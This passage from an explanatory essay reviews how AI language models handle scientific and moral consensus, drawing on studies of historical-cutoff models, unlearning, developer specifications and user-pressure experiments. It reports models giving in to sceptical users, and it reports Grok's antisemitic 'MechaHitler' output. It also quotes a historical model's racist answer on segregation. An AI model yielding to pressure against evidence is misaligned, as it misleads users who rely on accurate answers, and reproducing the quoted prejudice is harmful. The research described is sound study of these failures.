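Only the answer on marriage clearly conflicts with a view that nearly all Americans now share. People still disagree about the death penalty. The answer on spanking makes talkie look more consistent than it was, because some of its completions supported spanking and others opposed it.

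Other historical models produce similarly prejudiced text. Kocur's models make antisemitic statements, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of Classical Chinese, warns of offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It answered no, and that "black and white should be kept separate."

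These answers resemble much that people published at the time, but it is hard to check how well they match public opinion. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's side on the eight Gallup questions with the oldest poll available, and the two agreed on five. Someone who tossed a coin for each question would do at least that well more than a third of the time:

(56 + 28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 256 = 36%

The polls also date from the mid-1930s to 1969, so some of the disagreements may reflect changes in opinion after 1930. It is unclear how much the Claude models influenced the answers, because the paper describes the version of talkie it used as tuned to follow instructions in one place and untuned in another.

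### Did talkie change how people saw the past?

Yakura and colleagues wanted to know whether talkie could weaken the "illusion of moral decline", the common impression that people used to be kinder and more honest. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talkie or GPT-5.5. The participants chatted with their model and guessed how it had completed four of the sentences. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good:

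| Rating of people 100 years ago | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| talkie group | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| GPT-5.5 group | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Ratings of people today hardly changed, but the gap between those ratings and the ratings of people a century ago shifted by 0.87 points in the talkie group, compared with 0.08 in the other group. The talkie group at first rated people today 0.80 points lower than people of a century ago, and afterwards 0.07 points higher. The researchers took the second measurement within minutes, so the effect may not last.

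It isn't clear that the participants' new view was better founded than the old one. What talkie writes about interracial marriage reveals little about whether people in 1930 were honest or kind to their neighbours. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of topics may have caused part of the change. The two models also differed in size and style, and participants knew which kind they were using. A better comparison would be the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built, which has the same design as talkie but was trained on recent web pages.

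### Could they be tested on the five episodes?

There seems to be no published test of these models on continental drift, ulcers, dietary fat or eugenics. Yakura and colleagues included two questions about homosexuality, but neither was about whether it is an illness, and they don't print the answers.

Three of the episodes are too recent for the models in the table. The latest cutoff is 1946, which is before the first DSM, decades before the Senate committee's advice on fat, and before most of the period in which doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Copyright makes later cutoffs harder. Levine and colleagues, for example, chose the end of 1930 because American works up to then are in the public domain.

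Ranke-4B would be a good way to test how a model trained on an earlier consensus would treat eugenics. The training data for its 1913 version can contain very little public criticism of eugenics by American geneticists, but the data for the 1929 version could include Pearl's attack of 1927. Different answers from the two versions would suggest that such models can reflect a change in expert opinion. If the answers were the same, the models might just be repeating whichever view took up the most text in their training data.

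The number of pages supporting a view matters because a model doesn't automatically give experts more weight. Everything printed by 1930 includes far more newspapers and novels than geology journals, so a model trained on all of it might not give the geologists' answer about continental drift. Its answer might also be out of date for 1930. TypewriterLM's training text goes back to 1700 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so some of its "1913" views may have been old-fashioned by 1913.

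Many people also left little or nothing in print. Carrie Buck's account of her own case, for example, would be much harder to find in a library from 1930 than the Supreme Court's opinion about her. Polay and colleagues argue that talkie's sources probably over-represent white, male and elite writers, and complain that this is hard to check because its developers have not released the training text. Yakura and colleagues similarly say that such a model extends what people wrote and preserved but doesn't represent what "people in 1930" believed.

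A more capable model might also have noticed mistakes that its sources missed. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. talkie is far from being able to do that. Given a few examples in Python, a modern programming language, it can write some correct programs, but only very short ones or small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it worked out how to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

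So we can infer little from talkie's agreement with its sources about what a stronger model would have done. A strong model in 1913 might have worked out, as Punnett did in 1917, that selection removes a rare recessive gene very slowly, because the result requires only algebra. It could not have discovered the magnetic stripes on the sea floor by reading, because nobody had measured them yet.

### Retracted claims in current models

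Current models have a related problem, because they learn from scientific papers that journals later retract. They can also learn claims that were never true. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) mentions models that treated "Bixonimania", a made-up disease, as real.

Paul and colleagues tested whether developers can remove such claims after training. They collected 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in a text collection used to train OLMo, an open model. They wrote several questions about each claim and divided the questions into two sets. They trained the model to stop giving its original answers to one set, and checked whether it also stopped giving its original answers to the other. If the model had lost the claim, its answers to both sets should have changed.

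They tried several methods on OLMo and on Llama, a model from Meta. The table gives one result for each, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original ones. The last column is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| OLMo, after | 45% | 78% | 59% |
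| Llama, before | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama, after | 33% | 13% | 51% |

OLMo stopped giving about half of its old answers to the questions it had trained on, but kept nearly all of its old answers to the others. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to suppress particular wordings and leave the claim itself in place. Llama's answers to both sets changed, but it also lost 14 points on general knowledge and did worse on questions about earlier papers that the retracted ones had cited. That looks more like general damage than the removal of particular claims.

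Paul and colleagues used OLMo's own answers to decide which questions to keep, so the 88% doesn't mean that OLMo accepts 88% of retracted claims. Journals retract some papers for reasons such as plagiarism, so a retracted claim can still be true. The study also doesn't measure how often a model brings up retracted claims in ordinary conversation.

Removing a retracted paper's claims from a model may not be the right goal. A doctor who learns that a journal has retracted a paper still needs to remember what it said in case a patient asks about it. Similarly, a model would be more useful if it could explain both what the paper claimed and why the journal withdrew it.

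## How do today's AI systems treat consensus?

An AI assistant's answer about vaccines or climate change depends on the text its model learned from and on what the developer did afterwards. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2025) describes three stages. Training on a huge amount of text makes common answers likely and rare or new ones unlikely. Further training teaches the model which of the likely answers people prefer. Finally, an assistant that can search the web may find and use newer sources. Hausfather thinks the result usually comes close to mainstream science, even in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, though he points out that it isn't a vote of experts.

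The first stage favours an old consensus over a new one. In 1995, a year after the conference that recommended antibiotics for ulcers, most of what doctors had written about ulcers still blamed acid or stress. A model trained on all of that writing could easily have given the outdated answer. Searching helps, but it can also bring in fringe work. When researchers set up custom models to prioritise a few fringe physics papers, the models wrote fluent answers that contradicted the consensus, and non-experts found it hard to tell that anything was wrong.

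### What developers tell their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, one of its principles, "Seek the truth together", is that models should help users make their own decisions and not steer them towards an agenda. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, so users can override it, for example by asking for a one-sided essay. Under that rule, OpenAI asked models to give competing views attention in proportion to the evidence for them, which should prevent false balance.

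Later versions of the Model Spec added detail. OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because people often build a claim into a question, as when someone asks how vaccines cause autism and so assumes that they do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a description and partly a target, so it isn't a reliable description of what the models do.

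Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the Earth, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also wants Claude to base its confidence on the evidence, even when the evidence conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

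In 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Grok soon called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about Jewish people. Hausfather explains that writers who call their own text politically incorrect often express racist and antisemitic views, so the phrase made such views more likely in Grok's answers. On paper, the instruction is similar to what the other two companies ask for. Its failure shows that requiring evidence doesn't guarantee sensible answers.

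In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a truth-seeking model must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

These rules would probably lead to the same answer on whether smoking causes lung cancer. Their answers could differ when an official body contradicts the evidence, as the CDC did in November 2025 when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. Anthropic's rule favours the 25 years of research that found no link. Under the executive order, the answer depends on whether the CDC's page counts as reliable information. If it does, the reliable information is contradictory and the model should express uncertainty; otherwise, there is little uncertainty to acknowledge.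 OpenAI's rule makes the evidence decisive, but a model still has to judge which sources report it faithfully.

### Do models give way to a sceptical user?

Developers worry about sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe. On a settled question, a sycophantic model would probably slide into false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions concerned climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon kept each question the same and varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical. (The paper gives the total as 135,000 responses, though its own breakdown of the design multiplies to 202,500.)

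None of the models shifted to false balance on climate. Strong scepticism from the user nearly tripled Llama's use of phrases asserting the consensus, somewhat increased Qwen's, and hardly changed Mistral's. A user who sounded concerned had almost no effect on any of them.

Counting phrases is a crude way to measure firmness, since anyone who answers a sceptic has more reason to mention the consensus. Cheon therefore had another model compare pairs of Llama's answers, and it judged the answer to the sceptic firmer in 63.6% of pairs, which is more than chance would produce. A judge that scored each answer from 0 to 3 found almost no change, because nearly every answer was already close to the best score. So the evidence that models held their position is stronger than the evidence that Llama became firmer with sceptics.

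Llama's response to sceptics also varied by subject:

| Change in Llama's consensus phrases with a strongly sceptical user | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about established facts | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Myths the user asserts | +0.133 | −0.050 |

Llama corrected vaccine myths a little less firmly when the user seemed to believe them, which is when a correction matters most. Qwen showed no such drop in its overall response to vaccine questions.

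The results changed again in a longer conversation of five increasingly sceptical messages about climate. Llama became firmer in rebutting myths but less firm in stating basic facts. Qwen's firmness fell the most overall, and Mistral, which had barely reacted to a single message, became firmer. Cheon used only a modest number of questions for this part, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

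### When users dispute the evidence

Models did much worse in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 770 claims from two official US climate assessments, whose authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. They asked 19 open models to pick the right rating. Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added a summary of the evidence, then the gaps in the research, and finally the assessment authors' explanation of their rating. In some conditions a user also pushed for a wrong rating by asserting it, asking whether the model was sure, or citing researchers who supposedly agreed.

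Cheon's three models, or close versions of them, were among the 19. The table shows how often they chose the right rating. In every column after the first, the user appealed to other researchers.

| Model | Claim only, no pressure | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Explanation of rating added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
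| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Mistral, which hardly reacted to Cheon's sceptics, did very badly here. Llama did better against appeals to researchers but fell to 14.7% when the user just questioned the rating. Information about research gaps made Llama more likely to give in, as if what scientists don't know strengthened the user's objection. The last column is the most worrying because these models still got at least four in ten wrong when given the explanation of the rating, which normally includes the rating itself.

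Sycophancy explains only part of this. In the claim-only condition, the user's report about other researchers is the only evidence in the prompt, and it might reasonably sway a person who knew nothing else. The user's message also ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that complied may have been following an instruction, as developers train models to do. Both explanations are weaker when the prompt contains the assessment's own evidence.

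The two studies are easier to reconcile given the questions they asked. Cheon asked about famous claims that people have defended in print many times, while Koneru and colleagues asked for a precise degree of confidence in claims that few people have discussed. A model's answers on vaccines and evolution may stay firm partly because it has so many ready-made replies to draw on.

Larger models tended to do better, though accuracy did not rise steadily with size. When given only the claim and an appeal to other researchers, two Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters got nothing right, while Qwen2.5-32B got 36% right. All these models are far smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the leading assistants would perform.

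### Evidence or habit?

A model can keep giving the consensus answer because the evidence supports it, or because that answer usually follows that question. The smallest model that Koneru and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, illustrates the second possibility. It scored 54.2% both with the claim alone and when the user cited other researchers. Of the 770 claims, 415 are rated "high", so a program that always answered "high" would score 53.9%. The model probably gave one answer nearly every time, so its unchanged score is not good evidence of independence.

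To try to separate good reasons for firmness from bad ones, Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's firmness was accidental, because the model had largely failed to register the user's doubt.

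The margins of error he reports imply only about 50 examples per model, and 72% is still better than guessing. A more basic problem is that the classifier can show whether a model registers the user's attitude, but not whether it registers the reasons for the consensus. A model could recognise every sceptic and still give a stock reply.

A better test is to change the question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses the Monty Hall problem as an example. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version altered to make the problem trivial. About a year later, models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people writing about the altered version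 or correcting the models by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another version, and a panel of models again answered it very differently from a panel of people.

That explanation may be right for those models, but it can't fully account for the best current ones. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had written down. A model may still recite on subjects where developers have trained it to be careful, even if it reasons well about mathematics.

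The same kind of test would work for consensus. A model that defends vaccines because of the evidence should also report that one vaccine, Pandemrix, raised the risk of narcolepsy in children after the 2009 flu pandemic, but one that defends them by habit might deny that risk or obscure it with reassurance. Cheon's questions couldn't distinguish between the two because the consensus answer was always right.

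### How well do models weigh evidence?

A model can hold a view because of the evidence only if it can judge evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested this ability on questions that have no well-known answer to repeat. A typical question is whether a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The models tested included OpenAI's July 2026 flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

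Given one true hypothesis and one false one, these two models rated the true one higher about three times in four. The probabilities they gave were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues scored each estimate by squaring its difference from 1 if the hypothesis was true, or from 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

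A model can rank hypotheses well and still score badly if its probabilities are too low. Suppose it gave 20% to every true hypothesis and 5% to every false one:

(0.8² + 0.05²) ÷ 2 = (0.64 + 0.0025) ÷ 2 = 0.32

The ranking is perfect, but the score is worse than that of someone who always answers 50%. The real models erred in this direction too. The error is partly understandable, since most drugs don't affect most genes and the researchers hadn't specified that half of these hypotheses were true. When the researchers instructed the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly but ranking got worse.

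The models also changed their estimates more than each new result justified, and the order of the results affected those estimates. A model that treated medical trials the same way might reject a sound treatment after one disappointing trial, even though trials often miss real benefits by chance.

Developers can improve this. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on tens of thousands of such questions, and one version reached a score of 0.18. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Such training may therefore teach a model how confident to be in general without teaching it which claims are more likely to be true.

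### Eight identical answers

Some medical AI systems run a question through the same model several times and accept an answer that keeps recurring. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, examined a system that draws eight answers from one model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed at once on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

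Eight answers from one model are even less independent than those of eight experts who copy each other's advice. If the model learned a mistake in training, every answer can repeat it.

Wang and colleagues therefore challenged the unanimous answers. They had the system search for documents that supported a different answer, then asked the model, Qwen3-8B, the question eight more times with those documents included. In one version, with no special encouragement to reconsider, the majority answer changed on 12.0% of the questions the model had got wrong and 3.6% of those it had got right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed no answers. So Qwen3-8B responded to the content of the challenge and not just to being challenged, unlike many of the models that Koneru and colleagues tested.

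The percentages work out roughly as follows for the 746 questions:

| | Originally wrong | Originally right | Share originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 12 | 23 | 34% |
| Answer survived | 88 | 623 | 12% |

A changed answer is a useful warning that the original may be wrong, although about two-thirds of the changed answers were right at first. An answer that doesn't change is hardly more trustworthy than before, since the chance that it is wrong falls from 13.4% to 12.4%.

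Wang and colleagues improved the method by combining the challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The system then answered only the 55% of unanimous questions that looked safest, and got 9% of those wrong. A doctor would still have to handle the other 45% without it.

### Could a test find a consensus that is about to fail?

One could try the same challenge on a scientific consensus by giving a model the best case against it and checking whether its answer changes. A search in 1975 for evidence that bacteria cause ulcers would have turned up Freedberg and Barron's 1940 report, which most doctors had forgotten, while one in 1957 for evidence against the link between smoking and cancer would have turned up Fisher's objection. A model would have had to recognise that Fisher's objection could be answered and that Freedberg and Barron's finding deserved a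 follow-up. In 1955, physicists took mirror symmetry for granted, and they had not yet recognised a 1928 experiment by Richard Cox and colleagues as evidence against it. To cast doubt on the symmetry, a model would have had to find that experiment and work out what the result meant.

A model would also have to decide which critics to take seriously. Collins and Thorne describe how physicists did this when Collins sent them a professionally written paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. The physicists declined to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to one another, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

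Models could check some of these signs in text, such as an author's publications and who cites them. But they measure standing in a field, and people with little standing have sometimes been right. Wegener was a meteorologist, and Marshall was still a trainee. A model that learned to ignore outsiders as efficiently as the physicists did would avoid much nonsense, but it would probably also have dismissed Wegener and Marshall.

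Even a good challenge is hard to calibrate. Wang and colleagues needed MedQA's answer key to work out how often a changed answer had been wrong. Under a key written in 1975, a model would have lost a point for answering that bacteria cause ulcers. Nobody has a key that shows which of today's consensus views are mistaken. Researchers could instead try the challenge on historical language models, since we now know which views in their training text were later overturned.

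## How confident should an AI system be in today's consensus?

Developers have to decide how an assistant should treat expert opinion without knowing which of today's consensus views are wrong. They can only choose a general policy and accept the mistakes it causes. Four policies are worth comparing:

- Defer: state the consensus and go along with it.
- Doubt everything: add a warning to every claim, because experts have been wrong before.
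- Match the evidence: state some claims firmly and others tentatively, depending on the type of claim and the quality of the evidence.
- Judge independently: let the assistant weigh the evidence itself and tell users when it disagrees with the experts.

### The case for and against each policy

Deferring to experts makes sense if they are usually right and language models are worse at weighing evidence. Models often are worse at it. Those that Igoe and colleagues tested on biology overreacted to new results and misjudged which experiments mattered. When asked how a drug affects a gene, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, and most gave too much weight to broad summaries of gene activity that were only indirectly relevant.

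The main objection to deference is that an assistant that defers to experts repeats all their mistakes. The assistant also needs a rule for deciding which experts to count. In 1955, an assistant that followed American geologists would have said that continents do not move, but if it had also counted South African geologists, it would have called the question open.

An assistant that doubted everything would never have assured anyone that continents stay put. But it would give the same warning about the shape of the Earth, so its warnings wouldn't help anyone work out which claims to worry about. They would also be inaccurate. Suppose that 97% of consensus claims are right. On the squared-error score that Igoe and colleagues used, where lower is better:

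Always 97% confident: 0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² = 0.029

Always 70% confident: 0.97 × 0.3² + 0.03 × 0.7² = 0.102

The assistant that sounds more humble does more than three times as badly.

If an AI system matches its confidence to the evidence, someone who hears "almost certainly" about smoking and "probably, if you're at high risk" about saturated fat learns that the evidence on smoking is stronger. But evidence can look good and still mislead. In 1975, an assistant would have stated confidently that acid causes ulcers, a view that was later overturned.

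Only an assistant that judges independently could notice a mistake before the experts do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that could do this. It records a contested claim as something a person or group has asserted, such as "most geologists say that continents don't move", which can be true even if continents do move. It treats the theory as one of several hypotheses, each with a probability based on how well it fits what people have observed. Such a system could give a probability near 100% that experts believe a theory, but a much lower probability that the theory is right.

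An independent assistant may also disagree with experts for bad reasons. Collins and Thorne point out that people who reject relativity run journals that look normal to non-scientists and have their own preprint server. Collins and Thorne think machines could do more in fields like molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They find it hard to see what computers could contribute to a question like whether to impose a lockdown, which depends on moral and social judgements.

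Another risk is that developers will mistake a model's giving in to user pressure for independent judgment. Several models that Koneru and colleagues tested contradicted the experts only after a user pushed them to.

An assistant can combine these policies in one answer by reporting what experts think, how good their evidence is, and whether it sees a reason to disagree.

### How much should a persuasive objection count?

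Suppose that 3% of claims of a certain kind are wrong. A persuasive counter-argument exists for 90% of the wrong ones, but also for 30% of the right ones, since clever people can make a good case against many true things. Out of 1,000 claims:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Persuasive counter-argument exists | 27 | 291 | 318 |
| No persuasive counter-argument | 3 | 679 | 682 |

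If someone picks a claim and finds a persuasive argument against it, the chance that the claim is wrong is 27 ÷ 318, or about 8.5%. That is nearly three times as high as before, but the claim is still right more than nine times out of ten. If a thorough search finds no such argument, the chance that the claim is wrong falls to 3 ÷ 682, or about 0.4%.

"They laughed at Wegener too" is a much weaker argument, because anyone can use it against any consensus. It applies equally to the 30 wrong claims and the 970 right ones, so the chance that a given claim is wrong stays at 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Someone who thought experts never fail can learn from it once that they sometimes do, but after that it gives no reason to doubt one claim more than another. Wegener's matching fossils did give such a reason, because most false theories don't have evidence like that.

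An 8.5% chance that a medical consensus is wrong can be enough to justify testing it. If a trial with 100 patients could settle the question, an assistant might reasonably answer that doctors are probably right but that somebody should still run the trial.

The calculation also shows how an assistant can go wrong in a long conversation. A user who repeats an argument in new words provides no new evidence, but a model that tripled the odds of error each time would put the probability of error at 22% after the second message and about 46% after the third.

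The 30% figure may change, because language models can now write a fluent case for almost anything. If persuasive arguments existed against 99% of wrong claims and 95% of right ones, hearing one would raise the chance that a claim is wrong only from 3% to 3.1%. Assistants would then have to pay less attention to how convincing an argument sounds and more to things they can check, such as whether a prediction failed.

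### Can models find what experts miss?

Models can already find many errors in scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial review tools on 10 psychology papers containing 100 planted errors in total. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems tended to miss different errors.

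*To Err Is Human* (2025) looked for mistakes in published AI papers, using a checker built on GPT-5. Human experts reviewed 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker could also propose a correct fix for about three-quarters of the mistakes it identified. Most of this work concerned errors with a clear right answer, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables.

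Finding a slip in a paper is much easier than finding a flaw in a consensus. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have been credited with catching nearly every error. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak created by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

Omissions caused much of the damage in the five episodes. Palmer didn't use a silver stain, Bieber's study included no gay men outside psychoanalysis, and the Senate committee's report on diet didn't mention the early trials. A model would have had to identify these omissions in order to object.

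A model whose confidence is well calibrated could also help experts decide what to test. When Igoe and colleagues had their trained model, Ibis0, choose which experiment to look at next, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. In 1975, disagreeing with the consensus on ulcers would have been most useful if it had led to a suggested test, such as looking at fresh stomach tissue with a silver stain.

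### Testing the policies on the past

The table gives a plausible answer under three of the policies, using only what people knew at the time. The last row is a consensus that survived, because a test of only overturned consensuses would favour the most sceptical policy. An assistant that doubted everything would have answered "experts may be wrong" in every row.

| Question and year | Defer | Match the evidence | Judge independently, at its best |
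|---|---|---|---|
| Should the state sterilise the "feeble-minded"? (1925) | Mental deficiency is hereditary, but experts disagree about sterilisation | Heredity plays some part, a single gene is doubtful, and the rest is a moral question | Even if one gene is to blame, most copies are in healthy carriers |
| Do continents move? (1955) | No, according to American geologists | Unresolved, because nobody has tested it directly | Holmes's currents could move them, so the lack of a proven mechanism is a weak objection |
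| Is homosexuality a mental disorder? (1970) | Yes | Doubtful, because the evidence comes mostly from patients | Hooker's results contradict the claim that all gay men are disturbed |
| Does eating less fat prevent heart disease? (1977) | Experts disagree | Possibly, but no trial has tested this exact advice | The trials so far show no clear drop in deaths |
| Does infection cause ulcers? (1985) | No, acid and stress do | Possibly, and someone should test antibiotics | Ulcers return when patients stop the acid drugs, so there may be another cause |
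| Does smoking cause lung cancer? (1970) | Yes | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, and a hidden gene could hardly explain such a large difference |

An assistant that deferred to expert consensus would have done badly on homosexuality and ulcers, and on continental drift if it had listened only to American experts. It would have done better than one might expect on dietary fat and sterilisation, provided that it deferred to the experts and not to the officials who claimed the experts' support.

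An AI system that doubted every consensus would give a tolerable answer in the first five rows and a terrible one in the last. A smoker in 1970 who was told only that experts may be wrong would have had an excuse to keep smoking.

Matching confidence to the evidence looks best, but hindsight biases the test in its favour, because anyone filling in such a table today knows which weaknesses to mention. The choice of years also favours this approach, since Marshall and Warren had published their results by 1985.

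The last column shows what a very good reader could have noticed at the time. A worse reader might have believed Davenport's promises in 1925, or preferred Fisher's genetic explanation to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Language models trained only on text from the period could help show which kind of reader an AI system is more likely to be.

### Two answers without hindsight

A patient with a duodenal ulcer who asked in 1985 whether bacteria could be the cause might have received this answer:

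> Most specialists blame stomach acid, perhaps made worse by stress. Drugs that reduce acid heal most ulcers within weeks, but the ulcers usually come back when patients stop taking them. Two doctors in Perth have found a bacterium in every duodenal ulcer patient they examined. One of the doctors swallowed it and developed gastritis, so it can probably inflame the stomach. Nobody has yet shown that it causes ulcers or that killing it stops them from returning. For now, I'd take the drug your doctor prescribed. If your ulcer keeps coming back, you could ask whether any hospital is testing antibiotics. A year-long trial comparing antibiotics with a placebo would tell us much more.

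This answer would have left most patients on a drug that didn't cure them. That still seems right for 1985, because antibiotics have side effects and nobody knew which ones would eradicate the bacterium. But patients would have learned from it that the question was open and what result to watch for.

An American legislator who asked in 1925 whether to vote for a sterilisation law might have received this one:

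> Many geneticists think that mental deficiency is inherited, and some blame a single gene. The evidence for a single gene is poor, because it comes largely from family histories in which critics such as David Heron have found serious faults. "Feeble-minded" is also a loose label that covers people with little in common. Even if the theory is right, sterilising everyone affected might reduce their number by only 10 to 17% in the next generation, because healthy people carry most copies of the gene. Whether the state may operate on people against their will is a moral question, and geneticists have no special authority on it. Two strong reasons to vote against are that the operation can't be undone if the theory turns out to be wrong, and that the people who would undergo it have had almost no say.

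Hindsight probably affects the end of this answer most. But the moral objection was already available, since Chesterton had published his book against eugenics three years earlier.

### One mistake, many users

Suppose that 1,000 doctors each have an independent 3% chance of being wrong about some treatment. About 30 will be wrong, but their patients can get a second opinion, and the other 970 doctors may notice the mistake. Now suppose that all 1,000 rely on the same AI assistant, which also has a 3% chance of being wrong. The average number of mistaken doctors is still 30, but now either none of them are wrong or all of them are, in which case a second opinion won't help.

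Real doctors aren't independent either. They read the same textbooks and copy one another, so the change is less drastic than the example suggests. The developer of a shared assistant can also correct it for everyone at once, whereas most American doctors kept prescribing the old ulcer drugs after the consensus had changed.

### Could opinion freeze?

An AI assistant might make a mistaken consensus last longer. Models learn from what people write, people learn from models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench false beliefs.

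In their mathematical model, one AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, which would lead them to the truth if they worked alone. But they also consult the AI, which forms its view by pooling theirs. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They become more confident, the AI learns from that confidence, and the same evidence gets counted again.

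The result depends on how much they trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With N − 1 people, the group fails to reach the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1:

100 × 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the group finds the truth

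100 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 1.1, so it settles on a false answer

Real assistants have far more than 100 users, but that doesn't automatically put them past the threshold, because Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each opinion less as the group grows. Their theorem also doesn't give the size of the error, which could be small, and their model leaves out people's ability to check facts.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. After 200 rounds, the simulated people had converged on an extreme view. This is weak evidence about real people because every participant was the same model and none could look anything up.

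Their real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. Variety turned downward at all three of the model updates they could study. Over the whole period, it fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

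The team says it doesn't know why the drops occurred. Users may have begun using the chatbot for different tasks, which would change the ideas in their messages without changing their beliefs. So the loop is plausible in theory, but nobody has yet shown that it has stopped opinion from changing on any question.

AI assistants have reason to be careful about deferring to consensus. If researchers take their views from assistants, and assistants take theirs from researchers, agreement among researchers becomes weaker evidence. An assistant can limit this problem by telling people where a claim comes from, since "three large trials found this" is easier to check than "experts agree."

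### Moral consensus

The history of eugenics suggests that some moral consensuses are wrong, although no experiment can show this. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, as with slavery.

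He first argues from history that it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Nearly every past society oppressed people on grounds such as race, sex or religion, started needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were good people. The Romans, for example, prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

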